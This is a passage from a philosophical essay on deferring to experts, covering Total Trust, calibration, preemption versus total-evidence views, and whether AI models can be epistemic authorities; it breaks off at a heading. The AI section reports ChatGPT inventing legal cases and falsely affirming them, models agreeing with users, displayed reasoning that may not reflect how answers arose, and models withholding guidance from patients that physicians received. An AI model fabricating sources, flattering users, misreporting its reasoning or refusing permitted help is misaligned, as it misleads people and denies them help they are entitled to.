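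Now suppose that you don't totally trust her. Her credence in rain is always either at least 90% or at most 80%, but when you learn that it is at least 90%, you become only 80% confident. If the ticket costs 85 cents, she will buy it exactly when her credence is at least 90%, and you will expect to lose 5 cents each time. You would do better to decide for yourself and refuse the ticket.

Decisions with more possible outcomes require you to trust the expert about quantities as well as claims. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which you shouldn't let the expert make every decision for you, even though learning that the expert's probability for any claim, even a conditional one, reaches some threshold would bring yours to that threshold too. In this case, a gamble wins 29 in one outcome and loses 3 or 13 in two others. The expert would expect to gain from it whichever of the possible probabilities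 they hold, but you expect to lose 0.26.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if you always expect your own estimate to score better on it than any other particular number. The Brier score is one such measure, but expecting the expert to do at least as well as you on that score alone isn't enough for Total Trust.

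Someone can have better credences than yours on average and still make particular decisions worse than you would. Suppose you give three outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the third is true, the expert has the same credences as you. Otherwise the expert rules out the third and gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. You should expect the expert to have a better Brier score than you on the first and third outcomes, and the same score on the second, to which you both always give 0.1. But if you learn that the expert is 0.9 sure of the first outcome, you can rule out the third, so your credence in the first should be only 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The expert would then pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first outcome is true, which you think is worth only 80 cents.

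### An overconfident forecaster worth trusting

We seldom defer to anyone about everything. The online essay *Local Trust*, which draws on Dorst and colleagues' results, considers trust limited to particular questions, such as whether it will rain. On a single question, you can totally trust someone without copying their credences, even if they have no doubts about their own expertise. The essay's example is a forecaster called Alice:

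| Alice's forecast | How often she makes it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 of the time | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | Never |

Before hearing her forecast, you think rain is 40% likely. If you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, you should be 70% confident, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. If you learn only that it is at least 75%, it might also be 100%, and she is always right when she is certain. Your credence should then be (1/15 + 1/3 × 0.7) / (1/15 + 1/3), or 75%. She also passes the test at the other thresholds, including the matching "at most" thresholds that trust on a single question requires.

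Suppose that on each of 150 days that fit the table, you can buy a 72-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains. With only your 40%, you would never buy one. Alice would buy one on the 10 days when she is certain, and gain $2.80. She would also buy one on the 50 days when she says 75%, and lose $1 overall because it rains on only 35 of them. Letting her decide would earn you $1.80. If you instead heard each forecast and bought only when she said 100%, you would earn $2.80.

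Total Trust is a test of whether to let an expert make a decision for you before you know what the expert thinks. Someone who has already heard the forecast, like the patient, should use the credence that the forecast supports.

Alice passes narrowly. If she said 80% instead of 75% on the same days, learning that her forecast was at least 80% would still make you only 75% confident, and she would fail. An expert whose most confident claims are overconfident always fails, because no higher forecasts can make up for them. Tetlock's political experts fail because about a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. Underconfidence is less of a problem. The author's reply to a comment on *Local Trust* gives an example in which Alice's credence is 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. You should be happy to let her bet for you, though you could do even better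 by treating her 60% as certainty.

### Who deserves deference

These rules describe what it is to defer to someone, but not who deserves deference. Elga separates the two questions and says he has no substantive answer to the second, because it depends so much on the field.

Total Trust doesn't answer this either, because it compares only your credences with the expert's. A person who believes in phrenology can totally trust a phrenologist. The theorem then guarantees that this person will expect to make better decisions by relying on the phrenologist, but not that the decisions will be better. The condition on self-doubt doesn't rule this case out, since a phrenologist who has no doubts at all meets it.

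The reasons for trusting an expert have to come from outside these rules, such as from Goldman's five sources or a record of how often the expert was right at each level of confidence. The rules are still useful for finding out how much you trust someone. If a patient wouldn't rely on a doctor's 90% to make a decision that depends on whether the true figure is above 85%, the patient isn't taking the 90% at face value.

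### Two experts with different numbers

If one doctor says 90% and another says 60%, the patient can't adopt both probabilities. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that if you think two experts might disagree, it is incoherent to plan to adopt either expert's probability when you hear from only that one, and a weighted average with fixed weights when you hear from both.

Suppose two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, give probabilities A and B for rain. If you hear only A, your credence in rain should be A. But it should also equal the weighted average of A and the forecast you expect from Bert, so you must expect Bert's forecast to be A. Likewise, if you hear only B, you must expect Al's forecast to be B. The averages of A × B, A² and B² are therefore all equal. The average of (A − B)² is the average of A², minus twice the average of A × B, plus the average of B², which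 is zero, so you must be certain that Al and Bert will agree.

Gallow suspects that the mistake is to copy each expert individually. In one of his examples, Al and Bert each put the chance of rain at either 1/3 or 2/3. You could be 2/3 confident if both say 2/3, and 1/2 confident if they differ. If you heard only that Al says 2/3, you would be 7/12 confident, because Bert might disagree. Another option is to rank the experts and follow only the better one.

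When the experts are independent, I would give up the averaging instead, even when they agree. In the section on Goldman, two independent doctors both called the lump benign. Either opinion alone justified a credence of 0.80, but together they justified 0.94. Any weighted average of 0.80 and 0.80 is 0.80, so averaging misses the extra support from their independent agreement. Gallow finds it implausible to depart from a number both experts agree on, and he may be right about Al and Bert, because they discuss their forecasts before settling on them.

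Varying the weights doesn't always help. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, reports Snow Zhang's result that if the experts' credences can take only finitely many values, you can't follow all three of these rules: adopt an expert's credence when it's the only one you know, adopt the experts' shared credence when they agree, and always land strictly between their credences when they disagree.

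Weatherson shows that you can do this if there are infinitely many possible values. In his example, one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but a hidden coin toss determined which is which. When they disagree, you should give more weight to the one with the more extreme credence, because that expert probably has more information. This is another way confidence can be evidence, but it depends on both experts responding perfectly to what they know.

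### Reports you never expected

All these rules assume that, before the expert speaks, you already have a view about how likely a claim is given each thing the expert might say about it. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, thinks this is too much to expect of real people. Suppose you open a weather app and are surprised to see a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. You had probably never thought about hurricanes in London, let alone how likely one would be if the app showed 30%.

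Roussos proposes that you set your credence to the expert's number and then adjust your other beliefs to fit. For the second step he often uses a method from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If a weather app gives a 60% chance of rain, you become 60% confident of rain but keep your views about what will happen if it rains and if it doesn't. If you think you are 50% likely to be late for work in the rain and 10% likely otherwise, your credence that you will be late becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34.

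This approach can handle more kinds of report than a rule about single probabilities. In another of his examples, Eva thinks she has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer and a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a particular mutation. A doctor tells her that the risk for carriers is about 23%. She should adopt that figure but not change her estimate of the chance that she is a carrier, so her overall risk stays at about 4% until her test results arrive. The approach also works for the hurricane. If you had thought that rain and sunshine were the only possibilities and equally likely, you should now give the hurricane 0.30 and rain and sunshine 0.35 each.

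Roussos intends this method for cases where the expert is close to ideal and the listener has no reason to doubt them. He argues that it can be reasonable to treat real experts as if they were calibrated when we don't know in which direction they err. But we often know something about the direction, as with doctors facing difficult cases. When a doctor's calibration is in doubt, the listener needs to ask how likely the doctor would be to say 90% if the lump were malignant, and Roussos's method leaves that question out.

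Adopting an expert's probability also can't resolve contradictions between experts, as Roussos admits. If one doctor says 40% and the next says 60%, a patient who defers to each in turn ends up at 60% only because that doctor spoke last. The patient can combine compatible reports, such as "above 50%" and "below 60%", but contradictory ones require another method, such as averaging them or asking the experts to agree on a probability.

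### Infinitely many possibilities

Dorst and colleagues prove their theorems only for a finite number of possibilities. Weatherson shows that three results about deference, including one of theirs, don't hold in general when there are infinitely many.

One of his examples concerns a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. You know only that, but a better-informed adviser learns that the number is at least x, where x happens to be the number itself. The adviser can bet that the number is greater than x, winning x if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. Since any exact value has probability zero, the adviser is certain of winning, but always loses. You would do better to make the decision yourself and not bet.

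Such cases matter for a general theory of deference, but they don't affect a patient who asks whether a lump is benign and gets an answer in whole percentages, because the patient has only finitely many possibilities to consider.

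## Whether an expert's word replaces your own reasons or is added to them

A patient who hears the doctor say 90% may already have some reason to think that the lump is benign, perhaps that it has been there for years without growing. The patient could set this reason aside and go only by what the doctor says. Philosophers call this preemption, and it leaves the patient exactly as sure as the doctor. On the total evidence view, the patient should weigh the doctor's opinion together with everything else they know, and may end up more or less sure than the doctor.

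### From obeying to believing

Preemption comes from Joseph Raz's account of practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His normal justification thesis is that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by judging those reasons yourself. The directive then replaces your own reasons. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing their hurry against the price of a ticket. The driver is still in a hurry, but that no longer counts in deciding whether to stop.

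Linda Zagzebski applied this account to belief in a 2012 book. Her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) restates her preemption thesis, that an authority's belief that p gives me a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than being added to them. She offers two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. You can do so if you judge, as conscientiously as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. You can also do so if you judge, just as conscientiously, that a belief you take from them is more likely to survive your own later reflection.

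Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski follows Raz's account of political authority too closely. A government that orders everyone to drive on the left creates a reason to do so, but a doctor who says a lump is benign can only pass on the force of reasons she already has for believing it. If she has none, her word is misleading.

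For the same reason, Keren thinks an authority must be more than just more likely than the listener to be right. Suppose Al is very likely to get a question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to. Al would do better by believing Sue, but that doesn't justify believing her. He would also need to be justified in thinking that Sue has good reasons, which is the condition in Hardwig's principle. Zagzebski acknowledges that her first test isn't sufficient in cases like this.

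### The track-record argument

Raz imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares, who knows only that a financial expert makes such decisions better. Zagzebski uses the same reasoning about beliefs. We can set it out as follows:

1. On some range of questions, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt the authority's answer, you will be right as often as the authority.
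3. If you give your own judgment some weight, it will sometimes win when you disagree.
4. When it wins, you will be right less often than if you had followed the authority.
5. So you will be right most often if you give your own judgment no weight.
6. You should form beliefs in the way that makes you right most often.

Therefore, the authority's judgment should replace yours.

Suppose you are right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and the authority about 90%, and your errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, we should expect these results:

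| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of them, or 79%. If you always follow the authority, you get 90 questions right. If you side with yourself in a random half of the disagreements, you get only 80.

Zagzebski compares this to experiments in which rats outperform people, according to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time. Rats predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People who match the frequencies without knowing which flash is coming are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

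But premise 3 is false for someone who weighs opinions correctly. Lackey points out that you could keep your own reasons and give the authority's opinion so much weight that it always outweighs them. That much weight is correct here because, if both answers were equally likely at first, the authority's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, while yours gives odds of only 7 to 3 for the other. Someone who weighs the two correctly therefore also follows the authority in every disagreement and gets 90 questions right.

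The weigher can also adjust their confidence according to whether they agree with the authority. When they agree, the answer is right 63 times out of 66, so the weigher can be 95% confident in it. When they disagree, the weigher can be 79% confident in the authority's answer. Someone who goes only by the authority's record will be 90% confident in both cases. The weigher's average Brier score is about 0.084, compared with 0.090 for the other person.

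### Questions you are better at

The authority may also be less reliable than you on some questions that you can identify. Suppose you are right 98% of the time about which medicines you have taken this week, while the doctor, who relies on your records, is right 90% of the time. If your errors and the doctor's are independent, you are right in 84% of the cases where you disagree, so you should keep your own view.

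Lackey suggests following an authority except when you know, or are certain, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the field. If you feel certain about 100 questions but are right about only 80, you will get ten fewer right if you overrule an authority who is right about 90. You need evidence that your certainty is reliable, just as you need evidence that the authority's is.

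Preemptionists can add that a doctor who is worse than you on some class of questions was never an authority for you on those questions. This saves their thesis but makes it harder to apply. Besides knowing that the doctor is right more often than you overall, you have to use your own knowledge to consider whether you can pick out any questions on which she isn't.

### Suspending judgment

Raz's investor must either sell the shares or keep them, but Keren points out that a believer can also suspend judgment. If you believe only the answers that you and the authority agree on, you will have 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. Your error rate will fall from 10% to under 5%.

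Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad errors are. You would gain 27 true beliefs and 7 false ones by also following the authority when you disagree. That is worthwhile unless a false belief is almost four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that you will do best by suspending when the authority does. She allows that someone who hates error more than they love truth may reasonably suspend more often. A listener who uses credences can avoid the dilemma by being 79% confident that the authority is right.

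Keren defends preemption differently, by considering what it means to trust someone. If Trevor says "trust me" and you believe him, he can't then criticize you for failing to check the other evidence, whereas Esther could if she had only shown you good evidence. Similarly, parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras. This is a plausible account of trust, but it doesn't show that a patient who trusts a doctor in this way will have more accurate beliefs than one who treats the doctor as a good source of evidence.

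### When the authority has already used your reasons

Multiplying the odds from your own reasons by the odds from an expert's judgment assumes that your errors are independent. Often they aren't, because a good authority has already considered your reasons. Suppose a patient starts with even odds that a lump is harmless, and the fact that it hasn't grown would by itself justify a credence of 70%. The doctor says 90%. If she didn't know the lump's history and her evidence is independent of it, the patient can multiply the odds, 9 × 7/3, to get 21 to 1, or about 95%. If she had asked about the history and allowed for it, the patient should stay at 90%, because multiplying the odds would count the same fact twice.

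Goldman's test for a second expert also applies to the listener. Your opinion adds nothing if you would agree with the authority equally often whether the authority was right or wrong. For example, if an authority is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and you agree 75% of the time in both cases, you are right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but your agreement is no evidence that the authority is right.

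| | You agree when the authority is right | You agree when the authority is wrong | Authority right when you agree | Authority right when you disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 30% | 95% | 79% |
| Your opinion adds nothing | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

To decide whether to ignore your own opinion, you need to know how often you share the authority's mistakes, as well as your track record and the authority's. Even when the authority has all your evidence, your agreement can occasionally help by showing that the authority didn't make a careless mistake, as when two people add up the same bill.

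Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann use this overlap to defend a more limited form of preemption, in which the authority's opinion is a defeater for the listener's own use of the evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares this to learning that the widgets in front of you are under a red light. They still look red, but that is no longer a reason to think they are red.

His main example is Sara, a pupil who hears that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events either are or aren't simultaneous. Sara can assume that Einstein knew about everyday experience and was better than she is at judging what it shows. If she also counts her own experience, she will move away from what she has reason to regard as the best assessment of that experience.

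Grundmann limits this argument to cases where you have no reason to think that you have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational conclusion. In Hexsel's version for credences, learning that an authority's credence is 0.9 gives you a reason to adopt 0.9, and your own evidence from that field no longer counts unless you have reason to think the authority ignored it.

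Lackey objects that you could give your own evidence some weight and still end up agreeing with the authority. Hexsel answers that any weight would move you away from 90%. But evidence that has weight by itself can have none once you know the doctor's opinion. The lump's history alone justifies 70%, but it adds nothing to a 90% that already reflects it. A patient who weighs everything correctly will then stay at 90%, as a preemptionist would, and the two views differ only in how they describe what happened to the patient's reason. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey rejects both always adding an authority's reasons to your own and always replacing your own with them.

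Another argument for deference is that it improves expected accuracy. If the doctor's credences are more accurate than yours, copying them makes yours as accurate as hers. To do better, you would have to know when she is wrong, and if you could reliably tell that, she wouldn't be an authority for you on those questions. This is a good reply to someone who overrules doctors on a hunch. But the weigher in the 70/90 example never overrules the authority and still has a better Brier score than someone who always says 90%.

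Copying the doctor's credence exactly also assumes you are certain she is the better judge. If you are only 95% sure of this, you might give her opinion a weight of 0.95 and yours 0.05. If she says 90% and you would have said 30%, you end up at 87%. Your opinion still counts, as the total evidence view requires, but it makes little difference. Like other averages, this one is unsuitable when you have evidence she lacks.

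### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisers rather than as authorities in Zagzebski's sense. Her model is a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony with the other evidence. If one expert's word replaced everything else, the jurors would have little to weigh. A good adviser also explains the reasons for a view and responds to the listener's concerns.

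One of her worries is about corrupt authorities. Suppose a churchgoer regards a pastor as an authority on morality, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. On Zagzebski's view, everything the churchgoer has learned about men and women stops counting for as long as the pastor remains an authority. Zagzebski's conscientiousness test may not help. Someone raised among white supremacists may honestly judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection, because the group supplied the beliefs they reflect with. People who later reject such an authority may also have gathered little other evidence.

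Weighing does not solve this problem, because a person raised in such a group will also use the group's beliefs to weigh evidence. But it at least lets contrary evidence accumulate, while preemption, on Lackey's reading, excludes future evidence as well as past evidence.

Lackey also thinks advisers are easier to identify than authorities when experts disagree, because a novice can tell who explains things clearly and listens well. But a well-coached expert can do both and still be wrong. These qualities help a novice decide whom to believe only if experts who have them are right more often.

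Jäger raises a different objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), arguing that preemption gives bad results even when the listener and the authority already agree. If a student has proved a theorem and then hears a mathematician confirm it, the preemption thesis implies that the student should now believe the theorem because the mathematician does, and no longer because of the proof. Jäger regards understanding as one of our main rational aims, and thinks that authorities should help people to understand. Katherine Dormandy similarly argues that a belief can rest on both an authority's word and one's own good reasons, and that it is better justified when it does.

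Grundmann can reply that the student keeps the preempted reasons and can still use the proof to see why the theorem is true. Zagzebski accepts that moral understanding can't come from testimony. But if the student followed the proof correctly, it seems strange that their belief shouldn't rest on it. Jäger's objection is strong against the claim that an authority's word should replace all other reasons. It is less relevant to how sure the student should be, which depends on whether the proof and the mathematician's word are independent evidence.

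### Low and high confidence

If the patient feels sure that the lump is benign but the doctor puts the probability at only 60%, the patient should become much less sure on the preemption view. The doctor's doubt replaces the patient's reasons, just as her confidence would have. On the total evidence view, the patient should first ask what the doctor has taken into account. If the doctor is well calibrated and has considered everything the patient knows, 60% is the right credence on either view.

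Suppose instead that the patient has noticed a change in the lump that is four times as common in malignant lumps as in benign ones. The doctor doesn't know about the change, and it is independent of what she saw on the scan, given whether the lump is benign.

| Doctor's credence that the lump is benign | Patient's credence without the new evidence | Patient's credence with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
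| 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% |

Constantin and Grundmann could accept the last column, because they let listeners use evidence that the authority lacks. Zagzebski's thesis, as she states it, has no such exception. The difference matters most when the doctor is unsure, since the patient's evidence hardly changes the result when the doctor is 99% sure.

These figures assume that the doctor is well calibrated, but someone can be better than you at choosing an answer and worse than you at saying how likely it is to be right. Suppose a doctor always says 99% and is right 70% of the time, while you have no idea and say 50%. Her Brier score is 0.29 and yours is 0.25, and lower is better. You have reason to accept her answers but not her 99%. The track-record argument supports only accepting her answers, because it is based on how often people are right, not on how sure they are.

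Being an expert in a field doesn't guarantee authority on every question in it. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), authority on a question depends on how well-founded the person's belief about it is. A radiologist who has only glanced at a scan is still an expert on scans, but may not be an authority on a lump it shows. If she says she is only 60% confident in her reading, the patient may be able to tell that she isn't an authority on it.

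### Absurd claims made confidently

Suppose your doctor firmly prescribes 4,000 pills an hour indefinitely. Zagzebski says that you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because you are surer that this dose is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide to your health. Preemption, in which an expert's word replaces your own reasons, would then no longer apply. Lackey replies that comparing the advice with what you already believe is just weighing it against your own reasons, which preemption is supposed to rule out.

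Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. If the authority's word has left your medical reasons with no weight, you can't use them against the authority, any more than you can use the widgets' red appearance to show that the light isn't red. You may use only reasons from outside the field, such as the fact that other doctors disagree. He adds that absurd-sounding claims can be true. For example, if you added 12 meters to a rope tied tightly around the equator, it would stand about 1.9 meters above the ground all the way round, though most people would expect it to lie almost on the ground.

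Bayes's theorem can account for both examples without dividing reasons by field. Suppose you first think there is a one-in-a-million chance that you need 4,000 pills an hour. The doctor would certainly tell you if you did, but would also tell you so by mistake or as a joke in one of every 10,000 visits if you didn't. Hearing the advice multiplies the odds by 10,000, but you should still be only about 1% confident that it is right. Now suppose you think the figure of 1.9 meters is 1% likely, and a mathematician's assertion of it also multiplies the odds by 10,000. You should become about 99% confident.

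Grundmann's warning still matters when you choose the starting probability. The fact that a claim seems absurd should count heavily against it only if absurd-seeming claims in that field usually turn out to be false. In modern physics, many have turned out to be true.

Confidence is least helpful when the expert is lying. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that preemption, the view that an expert's word replaces your own reasons, leaves people defenseless against experts who abuse their position. One of her cases, as Hexsel describes it, is a gynecologist who used his expertise to sexually assault patients for 30 years. If such a doctor says his actions are standard practice, preemption seems to require the patient to believe him and disregard her own sense that something is wrong.

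Hexsel answers that preemption applies only to what an authority believes, and the doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. If the assault has already begun, the patient also has plenty of reason to doubt his honesty. But much of her reason for thinking he is lying is that the procedure seems wrong. If her impressions of the procedure stopped counting once he spoke, she would lose some of her best evidence that he was lying.

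## Whether an AI model can be an epistemic authority

Suppose the patient uploads the scan to a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, and gets the answer that the lump is 90% likely to be benign. The patient could ask whether this answer is testimony, as the doctor's statement was, or whether the model is an epistemic authority for them, a source much better placed than they are to reach the truth about lumps. They could also ask only whether the answer gives them good reason to believe that the lump is probably benign.

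A source can give someone a good reason to believe something without being an authority. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) gives the example of Sam, who takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. Nobody has told Sam anything, and few people would call the thermometer an authority, but he has an excellent reason to believe that his daughter has a fever, because a thermometer is much more likely to show 38.2°C if she has one than if she doesn't. Similarly, a doctor's confidence supports a diagnosis if the doctor is more likely to be confident when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. A source can meet this condition without believing anything.

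### Belief, assertion and responsibility

Philosophers who deny that machines can testify usually say that machines have no beliefs, make no assertions or bear no responsibility for what they produce. Fricker (2023) argued in *Real and Fake Testimony* that a phone's spoken directions and ChatGPT's answers are fake testimony. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cites her 2025 article on human and AI testimony among works claiming that AI systems lack justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind.

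An AI model's lack of beliefs may not prevent it from testifying. Lackey, who thinks that only persons testify, describes a creationist teacher who testifies to the theory of evolution without believing it. Billy Wheeler asks why, if the teacher can testify without belief, a machine couldn't.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine that prints sentences asserts them only in an impoverished sense, because it can't decide to say something it doesn't believe. If it prints a falsehood, it has broken down rather than lied. Philip Nickel replies that designers can make a machine insincere. When an automated voice tells you that you are third in line, the designers may have chosen that number because they expect it to keep you from hanging up.

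The argument about responsibility comes from Sanford Goldberg. The makers of Sam's thermometer vouch for it in general, but nobody vouches for the reading of 38.2°C, so only Sam is responsible for believing it. Penny, however, gives Sam her word when she tells him that the clinic is open. Freiman and Miller answer with the example of a policeman who sends a paperboy to ask how his wife is. The question passes from neighbor to neighbor, and the answer "she's fine" comes back the same way. The boy is responsible only for repeating the message accurately, but he still testifies.

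Freiman and Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to seem enough like testimony and it meets a standard close enough to the one for testimony in the same setting. In 2020 they listed several differences between human and machine assertion. One was that machines followed scripts and couldn't easily switch contexts, which isn't true of today's language models. They also noted that machines make different kinds of error from people and lack a human speaker's moral worth, and both differences still hold.

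Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty considerations for and against the claim that chatbots make assertions. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suggests that AI output fits some conceptions of assertion better than others. The patient doesn't have to settle this, since the thermometer gives Sam a reason to believe on any of these views.

Sparrow et al. (2025) hold in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. But a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, even though nobody accepts responsibility for the rings. Responsibility matters because it gives people a reason to prevent mistakes. A doctor who could lose her license has a reason to be careful, and a company that must pay for its model's mistakes has a reason to test it. If nobody is responsible for a model's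 output, a patient has one less reason to expect it to be accurate, but may have other reasons.

### Testing and withdrawing claims

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more serious objection about how models produce their answers. They describe text generation as a random walk. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program picks one. Because this process separates likely continuations from unlikely ones without separating true from false, a generative system has "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". Even when a model writes "I'm not sure", they regard this as more text, not a sign of real doubt.

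In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, the reply was yes. If ChatGPT would have given that reply whether or not the cases existed, the reply was no evidence that they did. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm in 2023.

Many current models can do more than this. A model with access to a legal database can search for the case. If the search finds nothing, that result is added to the text the model continues from, and the model can then withdraw the citation. It can also write and run a program to check a calculation, then correct its answer. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare several sources, examine their own intermediate steps and backtrack when they find a conflict. These tests rely partly on things outside the model, but a doctor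 also relies on an outside test when she orders a biopsy to check a diagnosis.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They also concede that outside mechanisms can tie its output to the facts. We can measure whether they do. Suppose a model that searches keeps a citation 95% of the time if the case exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Even if we describe the model as a random walk, a kept citation has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which would raise a lawyer's credence that the case exists from 50% to about 90%.

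However, search doesn't guarantee good results. In a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, three legal research tools fabricated or misused sources in response to 17% to 33% of queries. Sometimes the case was real but didn't support the claim. Marchal and colleagues add that models generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback, but the study they cite is from 2023, and models can get such feedback by searching or running code. The objection is strongest against a model that answers from its training alone and weakest where a tool can show that an answer is wrong.

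Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that even when a model is accurate and well calibrated, a user who receives a finished answer skips the work of judging the evidence. This is true, but a patient who accepts a radiologist's reading skips that work too. Hardwig argued that this can be rational, because nobody has time to do all the work themselves.

### Authority without belief

Rico Hauswald has proposed a definition of epistemic authority that doesn't require the authority to have beliefs. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that, under this definition, an epistemic authority is anything that indicates whether a claim is true strongly enough that you should believe what it indicates. Some AI systems meet this definition. Bell objects that tree rings meet it too, which reduces authority to reliability.

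Marchal and colleagues also judge a system by what it does. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue goals such as gaining information without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. They take the reliabilist view that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

Several philosophers reject AI authority or limit it severely. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that something can't be an authority if nobody can hold it accountable. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and allow them at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Goldman's definition of an expert also rules out any system without beliefs, because it requires an expert to have true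 beliefs.

Jäger's definition of authority is a middle course. Under it, a source must be able and prepared to help you because it is in a much better position than you are. Unlike a tree, which isn't prepared to help anyone, a language model answers new questions in ordinary language. We can call a model "prepared" if it gives the help it can when asked, without supposing that it wants to.

IatroBench, a 2026 test of medical answers, presented 22 cases once as a patient's question and once as a physician's, with the same clinical facts. Across five models, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem was only told to see a professional. On Jäger's definition, such a model could be an authority for the psychiatrist but not for the patient.

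If a model has no beliefs or reasons, the four-premise argument about the doctor doesn't apply to it as it stands, because premises 3 and 4 concern the speaker's good reasons. But the patient still has good reason to believe the model's answer if they have good reason to think the model is usually right when it gives answers like this with high confidence. This simpler argument also works for a thermometer, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is an epistemic authority.

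### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Authority matters more to the question of whether a model's answer should replace the patient's own reasons. Lange uses the name "AI preemptionism" for the view that it should. The track-record argument seems to support preemption even more strongly for AI than for people. An accurate system doesn't get tired, and Lange says it is also free of social and economic pressures. The last point is doubtful, because the companies that train AI systems want to please customers, and language models tend to agree with their users.

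Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks three objections to ordinary preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system.

An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Users of a system with an excellent record may wrongly assume that it has already considered their reasons, especially if they can't see how it works. This is a good warning, though users can give a language model the missing facts, which they can't do with a system that accepts only images.

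People can also become trapped in a community with bad authorities. AI systems can shape what users read and believe without their noticing, and Lange says these systems show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning that might reveal a fault. Current language models often express doubt and show reasoning. But Marchal and colleagues point out that the displayed reasoning may be a plausible explanation for an answer the model reached in some other way, so it can hide a fault as well as reveal one.

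The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of a scan it was based on gives up her own medical reasons and gets none in return. The objection applies fully to a system that returns only a label, but a language model can offer reasons that the doctor can check against the scan, even if those reasons didn't produce its answer.

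Lange therefore proposes that a system's output should be added to the user's other reasons. The user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of these cases:

- The claim lies outside the field for which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

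In practice, this rule is very close to preemption with defeaters. Constantin and Grundmann already let listeners use evidence that an authority lacks, and Grundmann counts disagreement among experts as a reason for doubt. When none of Lange's four conditions holds, the user defers, and their own reasons make no difference.

Suppose a radiologist is right about 70% of scans and an AI system about 90%, with independent errors, like the listener and the authority in the track-record example. The radiologist should then be 95% confident when they agree, but only 79% confident in the system's answer when they disagree. Lange's definition, on which the output is one reason among others, supports these figures, but his rule does not. Under the rule, the radiologist should defer when they agree, and either defer or withhold judgment when they disagree, depending on whether 70% is comparable to 90%.

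Lange also hopes that his account will stop experts from losing their skills, because it requires them to stay alert for exceptions. But radiologists who defer by default would practice only looking for exceptions. They would keep more of their skill by reading each scan before seeing the system's answer. This would also give them the independent opinion that makes the 95% and 79% possible.

### Applying the rule

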